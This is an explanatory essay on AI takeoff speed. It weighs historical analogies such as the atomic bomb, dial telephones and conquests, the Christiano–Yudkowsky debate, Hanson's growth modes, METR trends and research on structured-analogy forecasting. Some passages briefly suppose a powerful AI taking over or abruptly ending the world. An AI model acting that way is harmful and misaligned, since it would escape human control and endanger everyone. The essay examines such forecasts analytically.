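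A jump that proves useful can also take a long time to displace older technology. The transatlantic flight of 1919 was far faster than the liners, but until the late 1950s more passengers crossed the Atlantic by sea than by air. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a long letter would have arrived sooner by ship, and the cable failed within about a month.

People can also lose their position without any jump. France fell in six weeks in 1940 to an army with fewer tanks. Dial telephones spread slowly and smoothly across the United States, but they could replace a town's operators overnight.

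Famous inventions are not reliable examples of sudden change either. Grace and her colleagues found no sudden change in deaths from syphilis when penicillin arrived, partly because an earlier drug already worked about as well, though it was much more unpleasant to take. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 may have brought 10 to 25 years' worth of progress at once, but the data are poor, and people kept using other methods to remove the seeds for at least sixty years.

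### The atomic bomb, measured two ways

In about a thousand years, the energy in a kilogram of the best explosive rose from about half that of TNT to about twice that of TNT. That is two doublings, or one every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons delivered about 4,500 times as much as TNT, which took a further eleven doublings, so at the old rate they arrived roughly

11 × 500 = 5,500 years

early. With exact dates and values, AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* gets around 7,000 years.

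The same study compared costs in 2014 dollars. In 1920 a ton of TNT cost about $10,500. In 1946 an extra atomic bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, or $111,000 with development costs spread over the first nine bombs. By this measure, the atomic bomb was no clear improvement over TNT. The evidence is weak, because the TNT figure leaves out the cost of the rest of the bomb and there are too few earlier prices to establish a trend.

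Whether the atomic bomb counts as a sudden change depends on the measure. By 1946, the destruction a government could buy with a fixed budget had changed little, but a single aircraft could destroy far more than before. In March 1945, around 300 American bombers burned much of Tokyo, killing roughly as many people as one aircraft killed at Hiroshima five months later.

In AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, Grace suggested that cost might change more smoothly than power per kilogram because people search hardest for improvements in whatever they care about most, and usually find many small ones. Armies care about the weight of their explosives, but they care more about the cost.

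The atomic bomb was also unusual in how late people realized it was possible. A few years before 1945, even most physicists did not think it was. According to AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, the United States tried to build one almost as soon as it knew that it could, and by then a huge project was already worth paying for. AI companies sell each generation of models while they build the next, whereas nobody had spent decades selling slightly weaker atomic bombs before the first one was built. This makes the bomb a poor precedent for AI unless researchers find a method as new to them as fission was to the physicists.

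### A four-year doubling before a one-year doubling

Paul Christiano made a broader case for gradual change in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the best version, and that a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI would be nearly as valuable. In his example, if a company could raise a sum of money to train an AI that could take over the world, somebody could probably have raised half as much six months earlier to train a less powerful one that would still transform the world, and made enormous profits in the meantime. He accepted that nuclear weapons were the biggest historical exception.

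Christiano also proposed a test, under which take-off counts as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even a slow take-off would be extremely fast by this definition. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, whereas at 3% a year doubling takes 23 years.

The test measures the whole economy, which can jump even if AI improves steadily. The LessWrong essay *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI may be too small a part of the economy to affect the total until shortly before it dominates. A reply to the essay gives a numerical example that treats AI as a perfect substitute for human labor, so total output is human output plus AI output. In the table, people produce 100 units every year, and year 0 is the start of the first one-year doubling.

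| Year | Total output if AI's output triples each year | Total output if AI's output grows tenfold each year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −4 | 101 | 100 |
| −3 | 104 | 100 |
| −2 | 111 | 100 |
| −1 | 133 | 101 |
| 0 | 200 | 113 |
| 1 | 400 | 225 |

In the first column, output almost doubles in the four years before year 0, and ordinary growth in human output would complete the doubling. Christiano would call that take-off slow. In the second column, the economy grows by about an eighth in four years and then doubles in one, which he would call fast. AI's output follows a smooth curve in both. Even in the slow version, four years before AI catches up with people, it produces only about 1% as much as they do, so an office worker watching the national statistics would get little warning.

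### Smooth totals and abrupt events

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, thinks this test measures the wrong thing. In an online debate with Christiano in September 2021, he said he expected world output to keep growing at about its usual rate until an AI abruptly ended the world. He argued that regulation and habit keep total output on trend, but that a sufficiently powerful AI could break from that trend without first persuading every regulator.

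Yudkowsky agreed that something weaker nearly always comes first, but denied that it must have a nearly equal effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor became self-sustaining, in Chicago in 1942, it was almost self-sustaining. What mattered was the multiplication factor, the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. Suppose a reactor starts with a million neutrons. After 10,000 generations, factors of 0.999 and 1.001 leave

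1,000,000 × 0.999^10,000 ≈ 45 neutrons and

1,000,000 × 1.001^10,000 ≈ 22 billion neutrons.

A 0.2% change in the cause can make the difference between a reaction that dies out and one that runs away. Yudkowsky thinks an AI's ability to improve itself could have a threshold of the same kind.

Christiano answered that people do nearly all the work of improving AI at first, and that AI's contribution should overtake theirs when it becomes about as fast as they are, with capability doubling in perhaps a year. He saw no reason why this would happen only once AI could double capability in ten seconds. On his account, the next doublings might take six months, then three months and so on, which would be dramatic but would leave people time to notice.

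The reactor shows that a smooth cause can have an abrupt effect. Applying it to AI also requires evidence that self-improvement has a sharp threshold and that AI will cross it quickly, and neither man had much. Amdahl's law somewhat supports Christiano's view, because an AI that can do 80% of the research would still have to wait for people to do the rest.

In his essay, Christiano had also asked for historical examples of sudden success from a single key insight. Yudkowsky offered the evolution of humans from apes, nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers, AlphaGo (the program that beat a world champion at Go in 2016), AlphaFold 2 (which predicts the shapes of proteins) and the transformer. This list has the same weakness as the examples of Poland, Mexico and California, because he chose every item for being sudden. But he also complained, with some justice, that Christiano treated smooth change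 as the default without naming cases, and assumed without saying so that AI belongs with competitive manufacturing, where many firms each make small improvements every year.

Yudkowsky and Christiano interpreted some of the examples differently. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo broke the trend in Go with little new technology. Christiano suspected that progress would look much smoother after accounting for spending, since DeepMind had put a large team on a problem that mostly lone programmers had worked on. He expected people to be spending so much on AI by the time it became powerful that no single company could make a similar jump by outspending the others. The hundreds of billions of dollars that technology companies plan to spend in 2026 support his prediction about spending, although heavy spending doesn't rule out a sudden jump from a new idea.

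The humans-and-apes example is the hardest to settle. Yudkowsky emphasised that a fairly small change to an ape's brain eventually led to nuclear power stations. Christiano replied that evolution did not select apes for usefulness, while AI developers try to make every model useful, so they should pick up the same gains earlier and in smaller steps.

Christiano also predicted that coding assistants would go from poor to slightly less poor and would greatly speed up programming before anything more drastic happened. The finding that AI has raised coding activity by up to 180% fits that prediction. It is at most weak evidence against Yudkowsky's view, because he had agreed in the chat that more primitive systems would come first.

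### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson drew a forecast of sudden change from the total itself. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes*, a paper from 2000, he divided human history into periods that each had a fairly steady growth rate. In round numbers, the human economy doubled every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 1,000 years after they took up farming, and every 15 years once industry was established. The two speed-ups were therefore

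250,000 / 1,000 = 250 times and 1,000 / 15 ≈ 67 times.

If another speed-up of that size followed, the economy would double every three weeks to three months. Hanson's forecasts of the doubling time have ranged from days to about a month, depending on how he fits the data. He noticed that the economy had grown by a factor of a few hundred in each period before the next began, and inferred that a new period might start within the century. He said the data suggested this only weakly.

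Two speed-ups provide very little evidence about the next one. If the logarithms of both come from the same normal distribution, the standard formula for predicting a third value from two gives an even chance that the next doubling time will fall between about two weeks and four and a half months. The 90% range runs from about 45 minutes to about 160 years, which includes a return to roughly the growth rate of the eighteenth century.

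Hanson's model fits the data best if farming substituted for hunting while industry complemented farming, which made the industrial transition the smoother of the two. If that pattern held for AI, systems that replace workers would bring a more abrupt change than systems that help them, but the pattern rests on only one example of each kind.

Christiano saw no sudden jumps in much the same history. His blog post *Hyperbolic growth* lists estimates of how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0: 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20, 15 and 20 years, and more than 20 years for the one still under way. No doubling was more than three times as fast as the one before it, so the list contains nothing like a fall in doubling time from four years to less than one, which would be a more than fourfold change. Kokotajlo applied the same fourfold test to longer records and found one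 possible exception, around the beginning of farming, where the data are sparse.

The list also supports Yudkowsky's point about totals, because the conquests of Mexico and Peru don't show up in it.

### Curves that remove a jump

Hanson's steps and Christiano's curve can both describe the same past because the analyst chooses what kind of line to draw. On a hyperbolic curve, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 100 years, the next three take 50, 25 and 12.5, and the infinite series of doublings adds up to 200 years, at which point the curve reaches infinity.

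The tonnage of British navy warships grew roughly hyperbolically between 1637 and 1876. AI Impacts counts eleven jumps of more than ten years ahead of a linear or exponential trend, but none when it uses a hyperbola. Using a hyperbola also shrinks the *Great Eastern*'s jump from about 400 years to 11 or 13. But the hyperbola also predicted infinitely large ships by the late 1860s, so a curve that makes past jumps disappear can still predict the next decade badly. World output has not kept to a hyperbola either, as its doubling time has not shortened since 1975.

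The choice of time window also affects how many jumps are found. Measured against the whole history of land speed records, no car made a jump of more than ten years. If each burst of progress counts as a separate trend, there are four such jumps, of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years. The larger change was in the rate of progress, which rose from 1.8 to 164 miles an hour per year around the time of the first jet-powered cars. In 14 of the 15 trends with a sharp change in rate, Grace found that the change came with a jump.

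The same difficulty arises with AI's own record. The research organisation METR measures the length of tasks that an AI can complete half of the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reported that this length had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. The LessWrong essay *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* found that two straight lines fitted the data better than one, even with a penalty for the extra line. It acknowledges that METR's methods could have produced the apparent change.

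Measuring jumps in years of earlier progress is also a demanding test for anything that improves this fast. If the length of task an AI can do doubles every 196 days, as on METR's measure, ten years of progress is more than 18 doublings, or a factor of about 400,000. An AI that could do one-hour tasks would have to jump to tasks that take one person 200 working years to count as a discontinuity. AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years in chess programs or image recognition, but even a two-year jump on METR's measure would multiply the length of task by about 13, which a bookkeeper would certainly notice.

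### What a fair sample would contain

To estimate how often a newcomer displaces people suddenly, a researcher would have to decide what counts as a case before looking at how any case ended. One definition might be any occasion when an outside group or a new method could have taken work, land or power from the people who held it. The list would have to include invasions that stalled, like the Soviet attack on Finland; migrations that the local economy absorbed, as Miami seems to have absorbed the Mariel Cubans; and gold rushes where prospectors found little and went home.

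Each entry would record preparation time and displacement time separately. The researcher would set a fixed standard for sudden displacement, such as a group losing half its land or jobs within five years, and then draw cases at random. Even thirty random cases would be far more informative than three chosen ones. If 20% of encounters end suddenly, thirty random cases should include about six sudden ones, and the chance of finding none is about 0.1%. If only 1% end suddenly, that chance is 74%.

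The cases would still not be independent, since Pizarro copied Cortés, and hundreds of American towns switched to dial telephones under one company's plan. Dramatic events also tend to leave more records, such as the chronicles and lawsuits that followed an expedition's capture of an emperor. A boatload of settlers who starved in their first winter may have left none.

Parts of such a sample exist. The Correlates of War project lists wars between states since 1816, with their dates and outcomes, so it includes failed invasions as well as successful ones. But it counts only wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths, which leaves out some of the fastest takeovers, such as Germany's occupation of Austria in March 1938, when the Austrian army did not fight. AI Impacts' collection covers technologies and includes no invasions, migrations or gold rushes. A researcher who wanted to combine the two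 would also have to decide how much weight to give a telephone exchange relative to a country.

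## Do historical analogies make forecasts more accurate?

When researchers tested analogies on strikes, company takeovers and government programmes, the analogies usually made forecasts somewhat more accurate, mainly when people thought of several and compared them carefully. But the tests were small, and few of them asked how fast anything would happen. Nobody has yet drawn a fair sample of invasions, migrations, gold rushes and inventions, so anyone forecasting AI from history still has to reason from a few episodes.

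### The first match that comes to mind

In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied how President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers decided in 1965 to bomb North Vietnam and send American troops to the South. Many of them compared Vietnam with Korea, where American troops had saved the South from a communist invasion but had also drawn China into the war. Khong argues that this comparison helps explain why they chose a build-up large enough to save South Vietnam but gradual enough to keep China out.

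George Ball, the under secretary of state, thought the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954 was a better guide to Vietnam than the Korean War, but he didn't persuade his colleagues. He also listed differences between Vietnam and Korea. For example, the United States had fought in Korea with United Nations backing, and South Korea's government was much more stable than South Vietnam's.

*Thinking in Time* (1986), by Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, recommends listing the similarities and differences between a past case and the present one before deciding anything. One of its cases is the swine flu scare of 1976, when a soldier's death at an army camp in New Jersey reminded health officials of the influenza of 1918, which had killed more than half a million Americans. The government set out to vaccinate the whole country and reached over 40 million people, but the epidemic never came. A list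 of differences could have included antibiotics, which doctors in 1918 did not have for the pneumonia that often followed influenza.

Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, suspect that people usually stop looking for analogies once they find one that supports the forecast they already favour. They give the example of an oil refinery that the US Environmental Protection Agency approved at Eastport, Maine. Officials relied on Milford Haven in Wales as the most similar site, although it hadn't operated long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 a tanker ran aground near there and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil. Similarly, someone who already expects a sudden AI take-off will probably think of Cortés before Hernando de Soto, whose expedition failed.

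### Eight disguised conflicts

Green and Armstrong designed a procedure to make people look for more analogies. An administrator describes the situation to be forecast and recruits experts, preferably at least five. Each expert lists as many similar cases as possible, notes how each resembles the situation and how it differs, and rates the similarity from 0 to 10. For each case, the expert also picks the possible outcome of the current situation that best matches what happened. The administrator then uses a fixed rule to turn these answers into a forecast.

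The study based each forecast on the case that the expert rated highest. One expert, considering a hostile bid for a telephone company, thought of a bank takeover, a merger of government agencies and a merger of two facilities, and rated them 8, 4 and 3. The bank takeover implied that the bid would succeed at about the price offered, so that became the forecast.

The researchers used eight real conflicts and disguised those that had already happened. They recruited experts by email, largely through mailing lists for specialists in conflict or forecasting, and gave them descriptions of up to two pages with three to six possible outcomes. Some experts used the procedure and others chose an outcome without it. The table shows how often each approach was right.

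| Conflict | Chance | Unaided experts | Structured analogies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hostile bid for a telephone company | 25% | 0% | 8% |
| Artists occupying a gallery | 17% | 10% | 27% |
| Sports players' pay | 25% | 18% | 57% |
| Employee's complaint about a downgraded job | 25% | 31% | 36% |
| Manufacturer's investment in new technology | 33% | 36% | 38% |
| Supermarket deal for selling appliances | 33% | 38% | 50% |
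| Two countries' dispute over river water | 33% | 50% | 92% |
| Nurses' pay | 33% | 73% | 57% |
| Average | 28% | 32% | 46% |

These averages also appear in the published article, Green and Armstrong (2007), *Structured analogies for forecasting*. The procedure reduced the share of wrong forecasts by

(68 − 54) / 68 ≈ 21%,

but even with its help, more than half of the forecasts were wrong.

Experts who thought of two or more similar cases averaged 56% accuracy, compared with 38% for those who thought of only one. Accuracy reached 60% when experts with two or more cases also had direct experience of the closest one, either themselves or through people close to them. The 60% figure comes from only 23 forecasts, so its margin of error is roughly 20 percentage points either way.

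These experts may have been accurate for reasons other than thinking of several cases. Someone who can recall three similar strikes probably knows more about strikes to begin with, and the researchers did not assign experts to the methods at random. General experience doesn't explain the result, though, because experts with at least five years in conflict management did slightly worse with the procedure than those with less.

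Counting cases was less accurate than choosing the closest one. When Green and Armstrong tried four rules that used all 210 of the experts' analogies, accuracy was only 39 or 40%. A forecaster who lists ten slow technologies and three fast conquests therefore can't settle how fast an AI transition would be by counting them. A long list is useful mainly because it may contain a better match than the first case that comes to mind.

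Experts also did badly when they ignored their own analogies. In 22 forecasts, they chose an outcome that their analogies did not support and were right 25% of the time, while the fixed rule would have been right 45% of the time. Confidence was not a good sign of accuracy either. INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* reports that in a related study of unaided forecasts, experts were right 28% of the time when they felt sure and 41% of the time when they had doubts.

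The experiment is hard to apply to AI for two reasons. First, the experts chose from a short list of outcomes that did not include timing, whereas the dispute over take-off is mostly about timing. Second, everyone who cites Cortés knows him only at second hand, and in the experiment analogies known that way led to correct forecasts 37% of the time, compared with 49% for those the experts knew directly.

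### Laptops and a spacecraft

A later test did include a question about speed. In *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014) asked 55 experts about two programmes in a European Union country. One gave students up to €400 towards a laptop, and the other taught parents about internet safety. The experts predicted how many weeks it would take for half of the eligible students to take part. They also predicted four percentages, such as the share of parents who would complete the training.

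Twenty experts worked unaided. Another twenty used a simpler version of structured analogies, in which they made the final forecast themselves. Ten used the Delphi method, in which they forecast anonymously, saw a summary of the group's answers and forecast again. The last five met in person, shared their analogies and agreed on a forecast. Average error was 8.4% lower than with unaided judgement in the structured analogies group, 27% lower in the Delphi group and 54.4% lower in the discussion group.

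The 8.4% gain comes entirely from the question about speed. Half of the eligible students had joined within three and a half weeks. Unaided experts' estimates were off by an average of 7.5 weeks, compared with 5.1 for those who used analogies and 2.5 for the discussion group. On the other four questions, the average error was larger with analogies, at about 72% of the true value compared with 65% without them. Analogies did help with predicting how fast people would adopt something, which is mildly encouraging, but only one question tested this.

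The restaurant group's success is also hard to interpret, because all five members had high expertise and there was only one such group. In Green and Armstrong's study, experts who discussed the problem with others were no more accurate than those who worked alone.

In *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*, Litsiou, Polychronakis and Karami gave business students a disguised description of a real space mission and asked how many of its objectives it would achieve, with five ranges to choose from. The students were right 22.6% of the time unaided and 27.3% with analogies, while guessing would have given 20%. The percentages match 12 correct answers out of 53 and 12 out of 44, so the apparent gain may only mean that fewer students took part the second time. Groups were right 57.1% of the time, but they met a week after the first session and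 had internet access.

*Superforecasting reality check* (Katsagounos, Thomakos and colleagues, 2020) also reports that extra training in structured analogies improved forecasts. Overall, the research supports the modest claim that people forecast better when they search carefully for analogies than when they rely on a hunch.

### Starting from a base rate

A forecaster with enough past cases can use a base rate instead of choosing the closest match. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once worked with a small team designing a course for Israeli high schools. As Green and Armstrong retell it, he asked each member how long the team would need to prepare its proposal, and their answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked an experienced member about similar teams. The man recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken at least seven years, and Kahneman's team ended up taking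 eight.

The man had known these facts when he made his own estimate, but he hadn't thought to use them. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) found something similar on a smaller scale in a study of 123 people. Participants were too optimistic about when they would finish a computer assignment, but less so if they first recalled similar tasks and described how those tasks related to the new one.

Larger forecasting tournaments also support using base rates. In the Good Judgment Project, volunteers forecast world events, and organisers trained some of them to consider several reference classes, average other people's predictions, extend trends and avoid common errors. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* reports that the trained forecasters were 6 to 11% more accurate each year than untrained ones. Reference classes were only part of the training, so the gain can't be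 attributed to them alone.

Base rates worked for Kahneman because many teams had designed school courses, and his was clearly another such team. There has been no earlier transition to advanced AI from which to take a base rate.

### Which class does AI belong to?

Every event belongs to many classes, which can have very different base rates. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A 50-year-old smoker who runs marathons could be classed with 50-year-olds, smokers or marathon runners, and each group has a different life expectancy. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. Insurers can often do this because they have records of millions of people. For AI, "new technologies" is a broad class with plenty of data, while "things that can do most human work" is a narrow class with few members other than people.

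In the 2021 essay *Taboo "Outside View"*, Kokotajlo complains that people hide this difficulty behind the respectable phrase "outside view". The phrase originally meant ignoring the details of a case and looking at statistics for similar ones, as Kahneman's colleague did. Kokotajlo found people using it for extending a trend, deferring to experts, adjusting for a suspected bias, and dismissing an idea because it sounded like science fiction. He guessed that only about a fifth of its uses involved a reference class.

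He thinks all these methods can be useful, but wants people to say which one they are using, because most of the methods lack the evidence that supports reference classes. He describes an analogy as a reference class with lower standards, since it can rest on fewer cases and looser similarities. By that definition, comparing AI with settlers is an analogy, and so is comparing it with electric motors, unless the forecaster has counted many other machines.

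A critical reviewer of the essay answered that people also misuse words like "truth", but nobody proposes giving those up. Another reader kept the terms to distinguish looking for patterns from looking at how something works. Kokotajlo accepted that a milder version of his advice was sensible but stood by the original.

Distinguishing patterns from mechanisms is useful because understanding a mechanism can make it possible to estimate things that past patterns don't reveal. In December 1938 the physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch used the measured masses of atomic nuclei to estimate how much energy a uranium atom would release when it split. Someone who had studied only the history of explosives could not have made that estimate.

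In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a 2005 email list exchange, one participant said that people tend to pick analogies after deciding what the answer should be, and that no outside view of AI's arrival exists. The other replied that any method can be biased and that comparisons may still be better than the alternatives. Green and Armstrong's results give some support to both, since their procedure beat unaided judgement but had to make experts look beyond the first case.

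### The weight does the work

A forecaster who can't choose between two classes may decide to use both. The following numbers are only an illustration.

Suppose AI will displace office workers either as slowly as a new tool would or as quickly as a sudden arrival of newcomers would. Measured from the day AI can do their jobs, the median time is 30 years for tools and 2 years for arrivals. In each class, the times follow a log-normal distribution with a spread of 0.7, so about two-thirds of cases fall between half and twice the median.

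For a class with a median of *m* years, the chance of displacement within five years is

Φ(ln(5/*m*) / 0.7),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. This comes to 0.5% for tools and 90.5% for arrivals. If the forecaster gives arrivals a weight *w*, the combined chance is

*w* × 0.905 + (1 − *w*) × 0.005.

With half the weight on arrivals, the answer is about 45%. With one-fifth, it is about 19%.

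Better historical data would change these answers much less than a different weight would. If historians found that arrivals take a median of 3 years, the 45% would fall to 39%. If they found that tools take 20 years rather than 30, it would rise by about one percentage point. But historians can't look up the weight, because it expresses how much AI resembles each class, and they have studied only the classes.

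Averaging can also produce a forecast that fits neither class. With equal weights, the median is

√(30 × 2) ≈ 7.7 years.

After about eight years, roughly 97% of arrivals would have displaced the existing group, but fewer than 3% of tools would have. A plan built around that date would come too late if AI acts like an arrival and much too early if it acts like a tool. Reporting both possibilities and the probability of each would be more useful.

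Evidence about AI itself can change the weight. If three years pass after AI becomes able to do these jobs and most of the workers still have them, the chance of that happening is about 28% for arrivals and almost 100% for tools. A forecaster who began with equal weights should now give arrivals

0.28 / (0.28 + 1.00) ≈ 22%.

By that point, though, a forecast made in advance would have been much more useful.

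### When a likeness supports a prediction

Philosophers have tried to explain why some analogies deserve more weight than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example of a weak analogy from 1785. Thomas Reid thought it not unreasonable to suppose that other planets had living things because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun, turn on an axis and in some cases have moons. He had little reason to think that those features made life on Earth possible.

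A stronger example comes from 1934, when a pharmacologist named Schaumann tested a compound structurally similar to morphine. It made the tails of mice curve into an S, which only morphine had been known to do. He guessed that it might also relieve pain, and later tests on animals and people proved him right. The similar structure and the effect on mice were both plausible signs that the two drugs acted on the body in the same way.

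The philosopher Mary Hesse set out such arguments in a table with one column for the past case and one for the new one. Similarities run across the table, while the causes that connect one feature to another run down each column. Her table could compare dial telephones with an AI that answers calls for a bank:

| | Dial telephones at AT&T | AI answering a bank's calls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Similarity | Replaced people who connected calls | Would replace people who answer calls |
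| Similarity | The company had built its billing and accounts around operators | The bank has built its records and complaints procedure around staff |
| Difference | Each town needed new switching equipment and new telephones | Customers keep the telephones they have |
| Speed | 59 years from the first installation to the last conversion | Decades? |

The dissertation *Analogical Reasoning and Plausibility in the Sciences* describes Hesse's principle as two requirements. In the past case, the known similarities must be causally connected to the feature the forecaster wants to predict. There must also be no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of connection holds in the new case.

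In the telephone example, the company's dependence on its operators helped cause the delay, so the bank might expect some delay for the same reason. Another cause was the need to replace equipment in every town, but the bank's customers don't need new telephones. The analogy therefore supports a prediction of some delay, but not of 59 years. Other differences, such as the headsets AT&T's operators wore and the switchboards they sat at, hardly matter because they don't explain the company's slow progress.

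Paul Bartha, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, has a more detailed account. He asks the person making the argument to state the connection in the past case explicitly, then show that it could apply more generally. He also distinguishes kinds of connection, because a cause, a correlation and a mathematical proof need different checks.

The paper *Analogical reasoning as an inference scheme* objects that Bartha's criteria depend on vague terms such as "relevant" and "critical", and that he doesn't show how to combine them into a precise conclusion. That is a problem for anyone trying to calculate the weight in the illustration. But his criteria can still help a forecaster reject an analogy whose supposed cause is missing from the new case, which is often easier than deciding exactly how much weight to give a good one.

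### A century in ten years

Some writers use history to help readers imagine a fast transition, without claiming that the past shows it will be fast. Pietsch makes a related distinction between predictive and conceptual analogies in *A causal approach to analogy*.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, describes a scenario in which all the discoveries and inventions of 1925 to 2025 arrive in the ten years after 1925. Scientists would discover nuclear fission in 1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. People would walk on the moon in 1929. The Second World War would last about seven months, and the Cuban missile crisis 31 hours.

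If everything sped up equally, nobody would notice, because people would also think and talk ten times as fast. The paper therefore offers another version, in which technology changes as much as it really did over the century, but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Governments would have a tenth of the usual time to judge new weapons and write new laws.

The tenfold speed-up is an assumption of the exercise, and a writer could choose any other figure. If the 680 years from 1340 to 2020 were compressed into five, each year would contain 136 years of history. Gutenberg would be printing by the end of the first year, and astronauts would reach the moon in August of the fifth. This timeline is vivid, but it isn't evidence that AI will speed history up by a factor of 136, or at all.

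Forethought's evidence for a fast transition is a separate argument about research. Forethought estimates that the research effort AI can supply is growing at least 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4%. If both trends continued until AI's contribution matched that of people, total research effort would grow much faster than it does now. That conclusion depends on those trends and on how much research has to wait for slow experiments, and the story about 1925 isn't evidence about either.

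Analogies can also warn people about mistakes or show where an old policy won't work. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) found both uses in the work it reviewed. Security breaches in the atomic bomb project suggest that expecting to keep their methods secret is not a good reason for AI developers to put off safety work. Arms inspectors' methods suit AI less well because software is hard to inspect, so some researchers propose monitoring the chips instead. The review also repeats the warning that nuclear weapons are a single case.

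A thought experiment can also warn of a problem. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the Cuban missile crisis negotiations, later wrote that if the government had had to decide within 24 hours, it would probably have taken a much riskier course. A tenfold speed-up would have given President Kennedy 31 hours for the whole crisis, and a twofold speed-up six and a half days.
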